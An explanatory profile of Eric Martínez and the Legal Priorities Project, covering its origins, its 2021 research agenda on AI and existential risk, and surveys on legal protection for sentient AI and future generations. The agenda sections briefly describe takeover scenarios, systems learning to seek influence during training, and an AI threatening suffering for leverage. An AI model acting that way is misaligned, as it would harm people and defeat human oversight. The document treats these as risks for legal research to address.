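# Eric Martínez and the Legal Priorities Project's research agenda

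## 2018 to 2020: how the Legal Priorities Project began and what Martínez did in it

Eric Martínez is a lawyer and cognitive scientist who studies how people, and lately machines, understand law. He co-founded the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a nonprofit that researchers at Harvard started to work out which legal problems most deserve study. It is now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and works only on artificial intelligence. *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, 2021), the research agenda that LPP announced on 6 January 2021, lists Martínez third among its ten authors. Because it is a group work, none of its arguments can safely be credited to him individually.

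Martínez trained in both law and cognitive science, which is unusual for a legal scholar. According to the University of Chicago Law School's profile page, *Eric Martínez*, he took his law degree (JD) at Harvard in 2019, spent the next year as a research associate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, and finished a doctorate in cognitive science there in 2024. He was a research fellow at LPP from 2020 to 2024, while working on the doctorate, and has sat on the board since 2020. He is a member of the Massachusetts bar and argues from statutes and cases, as most legal scholars do, but according to LawAI's staff page, *Eric Martínez*, he also uses behavioural experiments and analyses observational data.

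### From a student group to a nonprofit

The idea for LPP came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. They had previously seen little value in legal work. *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss's study of LPP in the Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics, quotes a participant's summary of the older attitude: "litigation is useless, law is useless". Law students in the movement used to hear that they should take highly paid jobs and give the money away.

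The founding has several dates, depending on what one counts. The autumn of 2018 is the date of the idea, in the announcement that the Legal Priorities Project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 August 2020. The start of actual work seems to belong to 2019. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project counts its grant applications from an "inception in late 2019", and LawAI's account of its origins, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, also has 2019, as the year in which Christoph Winter and Martínez "met and launched" the project at Harvard Law School. Bliss gives 2020, and means the registered charity. So does the 

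 EA Forum's wiki entry, *Legal Priorities Project*, where the founding falls in 2020 and the idea two years earlier.

The announcement credits the 2018 idea to the group, not to any individual, but if Winter and Martínez met in 2019, the idea is older than their partnership. Bliss describes the founders as "students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School", which fits Martínez in 2018, when he was still a student, better than in late 2019, when he had his degree and had moved to MIT.

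By the time of the public launch, the founders had registered the nonprofit, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a first summer research fellowship. Ben Delo, a British cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had funded the project in two rounds on the recommendation of Effective Giving, an organisation that advises philanthropists. The founders hoped to set up a centre at a leading law school in the United States or Britain within two years.

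Sources differ on how large a part Martínez played in starting the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). Its 2020 announcement presented Winter as the leader and listed three other founding team members, without ranking Martínez above the other two: Martínez, Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt, and Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021) introduced Winter as "the founder". The annual report for 2022 lists Martínez as one of five board members, and only he and Winter have LPP among their affiliations. LawAI now gives Martínez more prominence than any of these sources, saying that he launched the project with Winter and that O'Keefe and a "Jonas Freund" helped.

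Jonas Freund is almost certainly Jonas Schuett under a new surname, though this is an inference from their matching first names and careers. Both were there when the Legal Priorities Project was founded, and both went on to GovAI. The Project reported Schuett's move there in 2022, and LawAI lists it as Freund's current employer.

The accounts are broadly consistent. Winter led the project, and Martínez co-founded it and stayed on as a researcher, which may be why his part looks larger in hindsight. The accounts do not cover what he did day to day in the first two years.

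### Why rank legal problems at all

A reader can accept the early steps of LPP's argument without the later ones. The first step is Winter and colleagues' claim that setting priorities among causes is "both important and neglected" in legal research. In their view, scholars write on what interests them or what their field already discusses, and seldom ask how much depends on the answer. Bliss cites a study that offers some support from legal practice. In that 2008 study, by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, only 14 per cent of public interest law organisations went through extensive formal processes to make decisions. But professors may choose differently from campaigning organisations.

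The remedy was a field that LPP called legal priorities research. At its upper level, researchers decide which problems legal scholars should work on; at its lower level, they do the legal work on those problems. Winter stressed on Hear This Idea that the aim was to use law to address the world's biggest problems, not to find the biggest problems within law. One of his examples shows what the lower level might look like. In some legal systems, a person who sets fire to an empty house can be punished for the danger alone. Winter suggested that the same logic might already cover someone who develops a very powerful AI system without making sure that it will not go horribly wrong. A lawyer should therefore check what existing statutes cover before proposing a new one.

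Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Future people cannot vote and have no lobby, so legislators have little reason to consider them. Winter thought courts might do better, because judges in liberal democracies are often the ones who protect outvoted groups, but he called this an open question.

Two legal concepts make it hard to protect future generations through the courts. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights or duties, and standing is the right to bring a lawsuit before a court. People who do not yet exist cannot sue, and even living people who sue over long-run harm can be found to lack standing. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a climate case that Bliss cites, a federal appeals court held that 21 young plaintiffs lacked standing because a court could not remedy the harm. But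 in 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a national climate law, partly because of a duty of care towards future generations. Constitutional provisions may also achieve little. Winter's examples on Hear This Idea were Nigeria and South Sudan, which provided for funds for future generations in their constitutions but never created them.

The last claim is that some dangers are far larger than others. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. The two overlap, since a permanent dystopia could be both, but humanity might also survive, spread through space and cause suffering on that scale there. For that reason the Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, recommends work on the quality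 of the future as well as on humanity's survival.

The people Bliss studied relied on the philosopher Toby Ord for estimates of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten and from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, compared with one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord concedes that these are educated guesses, and the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a total below one per cent.

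The guesses matter because they greatly change the estimated value of a legal reform. Suppose a reform cut the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation (the probability multiplied by the number of lives), which is a large benefit even without longtermism. Counting the 10^16 future lives that appear in some estimates, it would save a trillion. That would far exceed the expected benefit of almost any other use of a lawyer's time, but only for someone who thinks that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, and who trusts the estimate of what the reform would do.

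The Legal Priorities Project chose its causes using a test common in effective altruism, under which a cause should be important, neglected by others and tractable, meaning that work on it can make a difference. In August 2020, it used this test to select four areas: AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. When a reader asked on the forum about nuclear war, the project replied that it was considering the subject, but that nuclear security might be less neglected than the other areas.

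### Five months inside LPP

Over five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, saw how the group applied this reasoning by observing 59 of its online meetings and reading internal documents. The wider study took three years and included 53 interviews with LPP members, affiliates and fellows and with advocates at other organisations, as well as more than twenty conferences and workshops.

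About twelve people attended LPP's general meetings, and their nationalities and legal training spanned Africa, Australia, Europe and the Americas. LPP did most of its work remotely. It spent its first year on the research agenda and on building a network of young lawyers, then began advising on policy in its second. During the study it also formed a litigation team made up of a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer.

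Bliss was struck by the order in which these lawyers made decisions. Campaigning lawyers usually start with a cause or a community they care about. LPP's members tried to start with no cause, chose one by the three-part test, and then worked backwards from the goal to the week's tasks. One internal chart began from a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", a goal that its authors admitted was too vague to guide decisions by itself. Members also asked what would happen if they did nothing. Before commenting on a planned United Nations declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the same hours.

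The test's result could change with circumstances. Early in the study, LPP concentrated on engineered pandemics because litigation over unsafe laboratories looked feasible, while AI seemed just as important but harder to influence through law. The group moved towards AI as opportunities for legislation appeared. This is decent evidence that the method influenced LPP's priorities and didn't merely justify a choice already made, though the group may also have been responding to funders and fashion.

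Bliss acknowledges in the article having come to take part in the Legal Priorities Project's strategy discussions and agreeing that existential risk matters. LPP also reported that Bliss was spending a year in residence as a senior research fellow, and listed the article among its academic papers. The description of meetings and procedures is probably reliable, but the praise for the group's openness to dissent deserves more caution, because Bliss was not a detached observer and people tend to argue politely in front of a guest they like.

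The article contains almost nothing about Martínez. He appears in its footnotes as a co-author of the agenda and of a survey of legal academics. He may also be among the interviewees, but they are anonymous, so readers cannot identify him.

### The objection from present injustice

Many critics think this work draws lawyers away from people who need them now. They argue that poverty, discrimination and unlawful detention are already harming identifiable people, while the risk of extinction is speculative and concerns people who may never exist. The criticism grew sharper in late 2022 with the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to work on existential risk who was later convicted of fraud, and journalists began to describe concern about such risks as a fantasy of technology billionaires. Bliss also heard the criticism from less hostile people. Lawmakers asked how they could think about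 extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", and some diplomats from poorer countries suspected that the subject would divert attention from their own people.

LPP's members and their allies answered that an existential catastrophe would kill or ruin people who are alive today, and that the poor would probably have the least protection. They also argued that measures against the worst pandemics help against lesser ones, which are more likely. Some interviewees appealed to equality, holding that when a person is born should matter no more than where. Some also kept in mind that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable death, so the event had to justify the expense.

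The appeal to people now alive is the strongest of these arguments, but it creates a problem for longtermism. If the danger to the living justifies the work, the far future adds little. Otherwise, the critics' complaint is still valid, because a lawyer's hours are limited and the person in detention gets fewer of them.

Several interviewees told Bliss that they did not "represent" future generations at all, because no lawyer can take instructions from them. Others assumed only that future people will want to survive, have their basic needs met, and keep their options open. Those assumptions seem right and support preventing extinction, but they give much less guidance on, say, which rights to write into a constitution.

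There is little evidence that the argument persuades people outside rich countries. An LPP member from Kenya led an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" compared with hunger and corruption. In a survey at the end, the fellows rated people in the far future as the cause deserving the most concern, but they had just spent eleven weeks studying the subject with the member who ran the survey.

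Winter said on Hear This Idea that setting priorities does not require longtermism, and that scholars may rank problems differently as long as they are explicit about how and why. A critic who puts present injustice first, and can defend that ranking, therefore accepts LPP's case for setting priorities and rejects only its case for longtermism.

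## January 2021: what the agenda says about AI, existential risk and artificial minds

The agenda has three parts. In the first, LPP argues for ranking legal problems and sets out its philosophical assumptions and method. The second covers AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research", or research on how legal scholars should choose their topics (for example, whether to concentrate on national or international law). Extreme climate change, one of the four areas LPP had named five months earlier, has no chapter, though the introduction still mentions it among the great dangers. The third part covers space governance and animal law, which LPP thought promising but had not yet compared closely enough with the other areas. An appendix points to useful work in philosophy, economics, psychology, political science and the study of long-run history.

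The agenda lists ten authors in the order Winter, Schuett, Martínez, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Renan Araújo, Nick Hollman, Jeff Sebo (a philosopher at New York University), Andrew Stawasz, O'Keefe and Giuliana Rotola. None of them seems to have said publicly who wrote what. When the Legal Priorities Project announced the agenda, it gave only the list of names and thanked thirty other people for comments and support. The formal citation reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research blog, has the same ten names and no further detail about authorship. Sebo's *curriculum vitae* (2026) includes the agenda among the articles without attributing any section to Sebo.

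The AI chapter contains some clues about who wrote it. O'Keefe had led a report on one of its proposals, Winter was writing about AI judges, and Schuett had written on the legal definition of AI. But colleagues can describe each other's work, and none of the clues suggests that Martínez wrote the chapter. The "Martinez (2019)" in a footnote on definitions of AI is Rex Martinez, whose *Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the Nevada Law Journal.

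### Accidents and the alignment problem

The AI chapter runs to about twenty pages, most of them questions followed by reading lists. The authors seldom try to answer the questions, so the chapter is better evidence of what LPP thought worth asking than of what it believed. Winter and colleagues found "surprisingly little" legal research on the long-term implications of AI. O'Keefe had written or co-written four of the eight exceptions they listed. The field has grown since then. In 2024, Arbel, Copus and colleagues published another research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, and none of its eight authors had worked on LPP's.

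The chapter's case for taking existential risk seriously rests partly on probability estimates, including Ord's one in ten for the next century and a range of 1 to 10 per cent from Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to effective altruists. An unpublished survey of leading AI safety and governance researchers, which Schuett helped to run, had given similar results.

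These estimates came from a fairly small circle of people between 2017 and 2020, and they don't all measure the same thing. Wiblin's was for a "serious catastrophe", which could be much less severe than an existential one. Winter and colleagues advise readers to take such numbers "with a grain of salt" and not to rely on the exact values. They conclude only that leading experts thought the risk high enough to take seriously. That conclusion is fair, although people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely than others to think AI is dangerous to begin with.

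The agenda sorts AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, following Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. An accident is any unintended and harmful behaviour by an AI system. In the scenario that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, a single system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world. In Paul Christiano's scenario, many systems learn to seek influence during training, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. The agenda cites eight criticisms of the first scenario but does not discuss them.

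Both scenarios involve the alignment problem, the difficulty of making advanced AI act in accordance with human values. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, the agenda divides the problem into a technical question, how to give a system values so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to give it.

Lawyers cannot solve the technical side. The authors mention two methods that researchers had proposed. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Lawmakers could require developers to use a method that works, or slow them down until their systems meet a safety standard. The authors ask who should write such rules and how far the rules would reach. Companies might follow strict European rules everywhere because it is easier to build one product than several, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.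 Governments might instead compete for AI companies by weakening their rules. The authors also ask whether existing regulators could do the job or whether AI needs new ones.

A safety law also has to define what it applies to. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2021) argues that existing definitions of AI are not good enough for legal use, and that lawmakers should instead name the technique, the use or the capability that creates the risk. Schuett's sample rule covers law enforcement's use of facial recognition based on supervised learning, a technique in which a system learns from labelled examples.

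The approach is harder to apply to AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Nobody could be sure which technique would produce it, and a general system has no one use. Schuett therefore suggested regulating capabilities that might lead to it, such as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that covers a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat, so the definition needs more work. (The paper also settles a small point about names. LawAI now lists it under Jonas Freund, so Freund and Schuett are the same person.)

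Winter's idea that criminal law might already punish reckless AI development also appears in the chapter, as a question. The example is section 221 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who puts a person in a helpless situation and so exposes them to a danger of death or serious injury. A prosecutor would have trouble using it against an AI developer, because the danger would be spread over everyone and might be very small for each person.

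The authors also ask how well liability would work. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue, so damages deter least where the harm is worst. One alternative they cite is to price in advance the risk that research imposes on the public.

The authors consider giving AI some aggregate of society's ethical views. They ask whose views to include, how to identify and combine them, and whether lawyers' methods for weighing conflicting interests would help. One such method is proportionality. A city that bans a demonstration, for example, may have to show a court that the ban served a legitimate aim, that changing the route would not have been enough, and that the gain in safety justified the loss of freedom. This gives judges an orderly way to reason about conflicts, but it does not tell them how much freedom is worth, which an AI designer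 would need to know.

They also ask how far the law could serve as a proxy for desirable values. Statutes and judgments have some advantages: they are public and detailed, and in a democracy they come from procedures that most people accept. But legislators have often written injustice into law, and an AI system that took its values from a country's law would adopt the injustice too and learn, among other things, that animals and computer programs are property.

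### Surveillance states, AI judges and races

Misuse means using AI with intent to cause harm. A terrorist group or rogue state might get control of powerful AI weapons. The authors ask whether the law should restrict some scientific knowledge to prevent this, and how far constitutions would allow such restrictions. In the other scenario, a government uses AI surveillance to suppress opposition permanently. If it also kept people's quality of life very low, that could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

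In the chapter, Winter and colleagues treat surveillance as both a danger and a remedy. They ask whether the law should ban some techniques, and note that San Francisco and Boston had begun to stop the police from using facial recognition. They also ask when stronger state surveillance would be justified to reduce other risks. They don't suggest how to choose between restricting surveillance and expanding it, which is hard because a state needs much the same powers to catch a terrorist with an AI weapon as to crush an opposition party.

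Courts could also help to make a bad regime permanent. The agenda uses the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's term "technological-legal lock-in" for this risk. Suppose a state hands most of its cases to AI judges that learned from past decisions. Human judges slowly reinterpret old rules as society changes, so that a word like "family" comes to cover households it once left out. AI judges might keep to the old reading, and later systems would learn from their decisions in turn. The values held when the state made the switch could then become very hard to change.

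The agenda asks how to weigh this danger against the benefits of AI judges, such as better access to justice, and how the danger would change as AI improved. Part of the problem comes from the limits of AI systems at the time, so more capable judges might adapt better. But someone would still have to decide which social changes they should follow, which is again the normative side of alignment.

Structural risks come from AI making the world less stable, even if no system malfunctions and nobody means harm. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let one country find another's hidden missiles, that country might be able to destroy them first, and in a crisis both countries would have a reason to strike early. The legal questions are how well treaties can ban particular uses of AI, and whether the operators of autonomous weapons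 can be criminally responsible for what the weapons do.

Races to develop AI first are the other structural danger. Companies or countries that expect a decisive advantage from winning may cut back on safety. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but none wants to do so alone, so the agenda's proposed tools are meant to create trust: minimum safety standards, audits, certification, and contracts that commit developers to responsible conduct. Competition law can get in the way, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product may look like a cartel. O'Keefe was already working on a paper about how companies could regulate themselves without breaking that law. LawAI lists it under September 2021, along with others from the same year on certification and AI judges. LPP's members had thus already begun to answer some of its questions about AI, which suggests that their existing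 interests, as well as the ranking method, shaped the list.

One odd question in this part is when it would be better for governments not to know that somebody was developing advanced AI. The authors worry that governments that understand AI's power will compete to control it, making a war between great powers more likely. But treaties and safety regulation require governments to know what developers are doing, so secrecy would defeat much of what the authors propose elsewhere.

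### Suffering risks and "mind crime"

Section 4.2 is about suffering risks (s-risks). Winter and colleagues write that if AI permanently locked in suffering on an astronomical scale, the result could be worse than extinction, which would make such scenarios "the worst kind of existential risks". They take this claim from Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017). There, it largely follows from Daniel's definition of s-risks as having the largest possible scope and severity, and it doesn't indicate how likely they are.

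One route to an s-risk is a "near miss", in which an AI has almost the right values. The authors imagine a system whose goal is to create as many happy minds as possible, but its definition of happiness is slightly wrong, so it fills the world with minds that suffer from depression or anxiety. For legal remedies, they refer the reader back to their questions about alignment. This is too quick, because according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, solving alignment with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. An AI could, for example, perfectly carry out the wishes of a cruel owner. The near miss also suggests that partial success at alignment could be worse than failure, since a system whose goals don't involve minds has less reason to create them.

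The chapter has no separate section on the moral and legal status of artificial minds, which Martínez later studied in a survey. It covers the subject in one paragraph, under the heading "Mind Crime". The term is Bostrom's, and here it refers to cases in which someone makes artificial minds suffer as a means to something else, such as simulating evolution or running an experiment. The authors argue that if artificial minds have moral status, and if there could be vast numbers of them, their suffering could be astronomical. They do not claim that such minds exist or that they would matter morally. Three legal questions follow.

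The agenda first asks what threshold an artificial mind should have to meet for the law to protect it. A company might, for example, train crisis hotline staff with a million simulated callers in despair. This would harm nobody if each caller were a script that picks its next line from a list, but most people would want to stop it if each were a working copy of a human brain. Lawmakers would have to draw a line between the two, perhaps at the capacity to feel pain or at self-awareness.

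Legal protection is also narrower than legal personhood. Cruelty laws protect dogs even though dogs are not legal persons. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to feel, since companies are legal persons. A legislature could therefore forbid the hotline exercise without giving the callers a right to own property or to sue.

Even with a threshold, people may not know whether a given system meets it, so the agenda includes the question of how the law should deal with uncertainty about moral status. Suppose a laboratory plans to put ten million simulated minds through a painful experiment, and experts see a 1 per cent chance that the minds can suffer. A court would disregard the minds if it required suffering to be more likely than not. A regulator that multiplied the probability by the number of minds would count 100,000 expected victims and probably stop the experiment.

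Neither approach is satisfactory. If the minds are all alike, then either all of them suffer or none does, so the regulator's figure of 100,000 is an average of two outcomes and could not itself occur. With enough copies, multiplying the probability of suffering by the number of minds would also make almost any small probability decisive. A more practical rule might require cheap precautions when the probability is low and stricter ones as the evidence grows. The agenda cites work by MacAskill and colleagues on moral uncertainty, which helps with doubts about which moral theory is right but less with the factual doubt about whether a particular machine feels anything.

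Finally, Winter and colleagues ask what can be learned from the debate about animal welfare, and they refer to their own chapter on animal law. There they call the separation between animal law and longtermism a mistake, and they doubt that advocates have to choose between incremental and fundamental legal change. Two of them, Stawasz and Sebo, later developed the argument in *Bridging Legal Longtermism and Animal Law* (2022). They point out that legal institutions generally class animals as "things", with little or no standing. They think the way people treat animals now may influence how they treat sentient AI later, and they recommend partial legal consideration where full consideration isn't achievable.

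For artificial minds, partial consideration might mean a committee like the ones that review animal experiments. The committee could ask the hotline company whether a thousand callers would work as well as a million, or whether simpler callers would, and it would not have to decide whether the callers were persons. Factory farming suggests acting early, because protection is much harder to pass once an industry depends on the practice.

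The animal debate also shows how large numbers can dominate this kind of reasoning. Stawasz and Sebo put the number of animals alive at about a sextillion (10^21), most of them microscopic. Even if the average animal mattered only one ten-billionth as much as the average human, animals would together matter more than ten times as much as all humans. Simulated minds would raise the same difficulty because they are easy to copy, and no legislature is likely to act on such a calculation.

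The comparison fails because the evidence of pain differs. A dog has a nervous system much like a human's and yelps when hurt, whereas a language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any.

Sebo has since written a good deal on these problems. Sebo's curriculum vitae lists a 2023 paper with Robert Long on moral consideration for AI systems, a 2025 paper on insects, AI systems and legal personhood, and work in preparation on research ethics for digital minds. This later interest is only weak evidence that Sebo wrote the "mind crime" paragraph in 2021.

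The section on suffering ends by discussing AI that intends harm. Traits like sadism and psychopathy may have helped some humans to survive and reproduce, and the authors think it at least somewhat plausible that training could produce similar behaviour in an AI, though they warn against seeing AI as too human. An AI might, for instance, threaten to cause suffering to win an escalating conflict. They suggest broader extortion laws and, where a state controls the AI, treaties against such threats. They admit it is unclear what else the law could do. Extortion law is unlikely to deter an AI willing to torture minds for leverage, so any useful rule would have to apply to its developers.

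### Sharing the gains, and a call for surveys

The chapter also covers what should happen if AI goes well. A few companies might earn profits equal to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, and the first distribution of that wealth could be hard to change afterwards. One proposal is the Windfall Clause, from a 2020 report led by O'Keefe, in which a company makes a voluntary but binding promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever reach that scale. Signing early costs little, because few companies will ever earn so much, but a company that did might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise. Other topics include competition law, corporate governance, sharing between countries, and intellectual property, such as the fact that a company can keep a trade secret indefinitely while patents and copyrights expire.

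Section 4.4, the last in the chapter, is about how legal scholars should study AI. It raises the questions of whether lawmakers should wait before regulating, to avoid a backlash, and whether public registers of potentially harmful AI systems would make later regulation easier. According to the section, many researchers try to predict the progress of AI, but hardly anyone tries to predict how the law will affect it.

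In section 4.4.3, Winter and colleagues propose literature reviews or surveys to find out what legal researchers working on AI think about existential risks, suffering risks and extreme benefits. Nobody knew their views at the time, when most legal work on AI dealt with existing systems and with subjects such as liability, data protection and discrimination. If most legal scholars thought the risks far-fetched, LPP would have to argue for its premises before it could recruit anyone. But if they took the risks seriously and didn't know what a lawyer could do about them, a list of research questions might be enough.

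Martínez, then partway through a doctorate in cognitive science, was well placed to run such a survey, though no source says that he proposed it. He and Winter surveyed legal academics soon afterwards, but they asked something narrower about AI. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022) reports that they asked whether the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the long-term future, including risks from AI. A scholar could agree with that and still think an AI catastrophe very unlikely.

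## 2021 to 2023: Martínez's surveys on sentient AI and future generations

Legal philosophers often appeal to what everyone supposedly thinks. Joseph Raz, for example, imagined a society of angels who follow public rules without threat of punishment, and claimed that "all" would recognise this as a legal system. Researchers in experimental jurisprudence check such claims by asking people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), they use surveys and experiments to study legal concepts such as consent, causation and intent, often with people who have no legal training.

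The method could help a programme like LPP's judge which reforms are feasible, since a legislature is unlikely to protect artificial minds if most voters find the idea absurd. People disagree more about whether public opinion also bears on which reforms are right. Martínez and Winter proposed a branch of the field for LPP's concerns, "experimental longtermist jurisprudence", in a book chapter of that name. They wanted it to help explain why legal systems protect future people so little, and to help assess whether that neglect is justified.

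### What Americans thought the law owes sentient AI

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter studied how far ordinary people would want the law to protect AI that can feel pleasure or pain. They recruited 1,069 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, using its option for a representative sample. They excluded eight people who failed a multiplication question meant to catch the inattentive, leaving 1,061.

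Respondents first rated how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each of nine groups, and how much it should, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). Welfare meant a group's rights, interests or well-being. The questionnaire described sentient AI as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". The near future meant the next 100 years, and the far future meant anything later.

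In the second part, on personhood and standing, respondents said which groups include "at least some 'persons'", insofar as the law should protect persons, and which should have the right to sue "in at least some possible cases". They could reject, lean against, lean towards or accept each proposition, or choose another answer such as "insufficient knowledge". Martínez and Winter counted "lean towards" and "accept" as endorsement and calculated percentages out of all respondents, including the undecided.

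| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Gap | Endorse personhood | Endorse standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the jurisdiction | 62 | 94 | +32 | 91% | 91% |
| People outside it | 39 | 68 | +29 | 80% | 71% |
| People in the near future | 34 | 70 | +36 | 64% | 44% |
| People in the far future | 25 | 63 | +38 | 62% | 41% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | +44 | 54% | 61% |
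| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | +32 | 48% | 48% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | +18 | 75% | 82% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | −32 | 54% | 67% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | +26 | 33% | 35% |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.) Sentient AI received the lowest ratings on every measure except the protection people wanted, where corporations were two points lower. Still, a third of the public is a large share for such an unfamiliar idea.

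Martínez and Winter describe the results as mixed. Respondents wanted sentient AI to have about twice the protection they thought it had. The ratio of desired to perceived protection was significantly higher for AI than for seven of the other eight groups, and similar only for people in the far future. Martínez and Winter suggest that the public may see AI as "even more neglected than other neglected groups".

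The ratio is a poor basis for that claim. It is high mainly because respondents thought AI had so little current protection. In points, the gap for AI is smaller than the gap for animals, the environment or any of the four groups of people. The ratio also depends on the method of calculation. Dividing one average by the other gives 2.1 for both sentient AI and the environment, so Martínez and Winter presumably averaged each respondent's own ratio, which gives extra weight to people who put current protection near zero. It is also hard to know what respondents meant by giving 24 points to the current protection of something they had to imagine.

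The personhood figures are rough too. American law treats corporations as persons, yet unions scored much higher, perhaps because a union's members are obviously persons. About 9 per cent of respondents did not endorse personhood even for people in their own country. But sentient AI scored 15 points below animals, the next-lowest group, and that gap is too large to attribute to noise.

Martínez and Winter conclude from these results that lay people don't think the capacity for pleasure and pain is enough for legal rights. People might care more about autonomy or taking part in social life, which some legal scholars have proposed as the basis of personhood. The figures for animals support this conclusion better than the figures for AI. Hardly anyone doubts that a dog feels pain, yet fewer than half of respondents endorsed personhood or standing for animals. In the case of AI, respondents who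 were sure that no machine can feel may have ignored the words "assuming its existence" and rated ordinary computers instead.

Law professors were far less willing than lay people to call AI a person. In a survey of more than 500 American law professors by Martínez and the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, just over 6 per cent counted some "artificially intelligent beings" as persons under the law. The two surveys' results also differed for other groups, so Martínez and Winter think lawyers and lay people understand the word "person" differently. That is plausible, but part of the difference on AI may be because the phrase "artificially intelligent beings" doesn't mention feelings.

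Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. They were also more likely to endorse personhood, with the odds rising by about a tenth for each step towards the liberal end of a seven-point scale. Martínez and Winter found no significant difference on standing, and they infer that views on who may sue depend less on empathy, but one null result is not enough to support that inference. Liberals and conservatives alike favoured protecting AI much less than protecting other neglected groups.

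### The AIMS survey, and a right people might accept

The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, began a similar survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), at almost the same time. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on its first three waves. The researchers questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023, then asked another 1,099 a longer list of questions that summer. They balanced each sample to match the census and weighted the answers.

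In 2021, 37.2 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". In 2023, 38 per cent did. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and moral concern for AI rose overall, but the change in support for legal rights was smaller than the margin of error.

These figures are close to Martínez and Winter's 33 and 35 per cent, although the questions differ. "Legal rights" might mean as little as a right not to be tortured, so more people would probably accept them than personhood. But Martínez and Winter only required respondents to accept that some sentient AI might be a person, or might sue in some cases, which is easier to agree with than a general statement. Both surveys found a sizeable minority in favour, but the close match may be a coincidence, since these differences may partly cancel out.

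AIMS also suggests that some people reject the premise. No wave had a majority who thought that AI could ever be sentient. Yet 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. These two views are compatible, since a person can believe that such a machine would deserve respect and, for that reason or out of fear, want nobody to build one. All these answers are more than three years old, and the 2021 ones predate ChatGPT.

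Martínez and Winter wondered whether people might favour some legal right for AI other than personhood or standing. An experiment by Lima and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues summarise, suggests they might favour protection from cruel treatment. Respondents tended to oppose most of the eleven possible AI rights they considered, including freedom of speech and the right to enter contracts, but not this one. Support for AI rights rose after respondents read a text correcting common misconceptions, especially if the text gave examples of nonhumans that already had rights.

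This helps with the question, raised in the agenda's paragraph on "mind crime", of what the debate over animal welfare can teach about artificial minds. The public seems more willing to accept something like a cruelty law for AI than to let a machine sue. The survey can't show what threshold an artificial mind should have to meet, or what the law should do when nobody knows whether a system feels anything, because Martínez and Winter told respondents to assume that it does. To study that uncertainty, they would have had to vary it, for instance by telling some respondents that there was a 1 per cent chance a system could feel pain and others that the chance was 50 per cent.

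### What legal academics thought about future generations

In their other 2021 survey, Martínez and Winter questioned 516 legal academics at leading universities around the English-speaking world. According to a summary by Riley Harris on the Effective Altruism Forum, 88.6 per cent were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal. They too rated current and desired legal protection from 0 to 100, but this survey divided the future more finely, at 25 and 100 years from now.

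The academics wanted somewhat less protection for people the further in the future they lived, but thought actual protection fell much faster. Winter said on Hear This Idea that they thought people living more than a century from now should get roughly the protection that people get today, and that the law currently gave those future people about a third of that.

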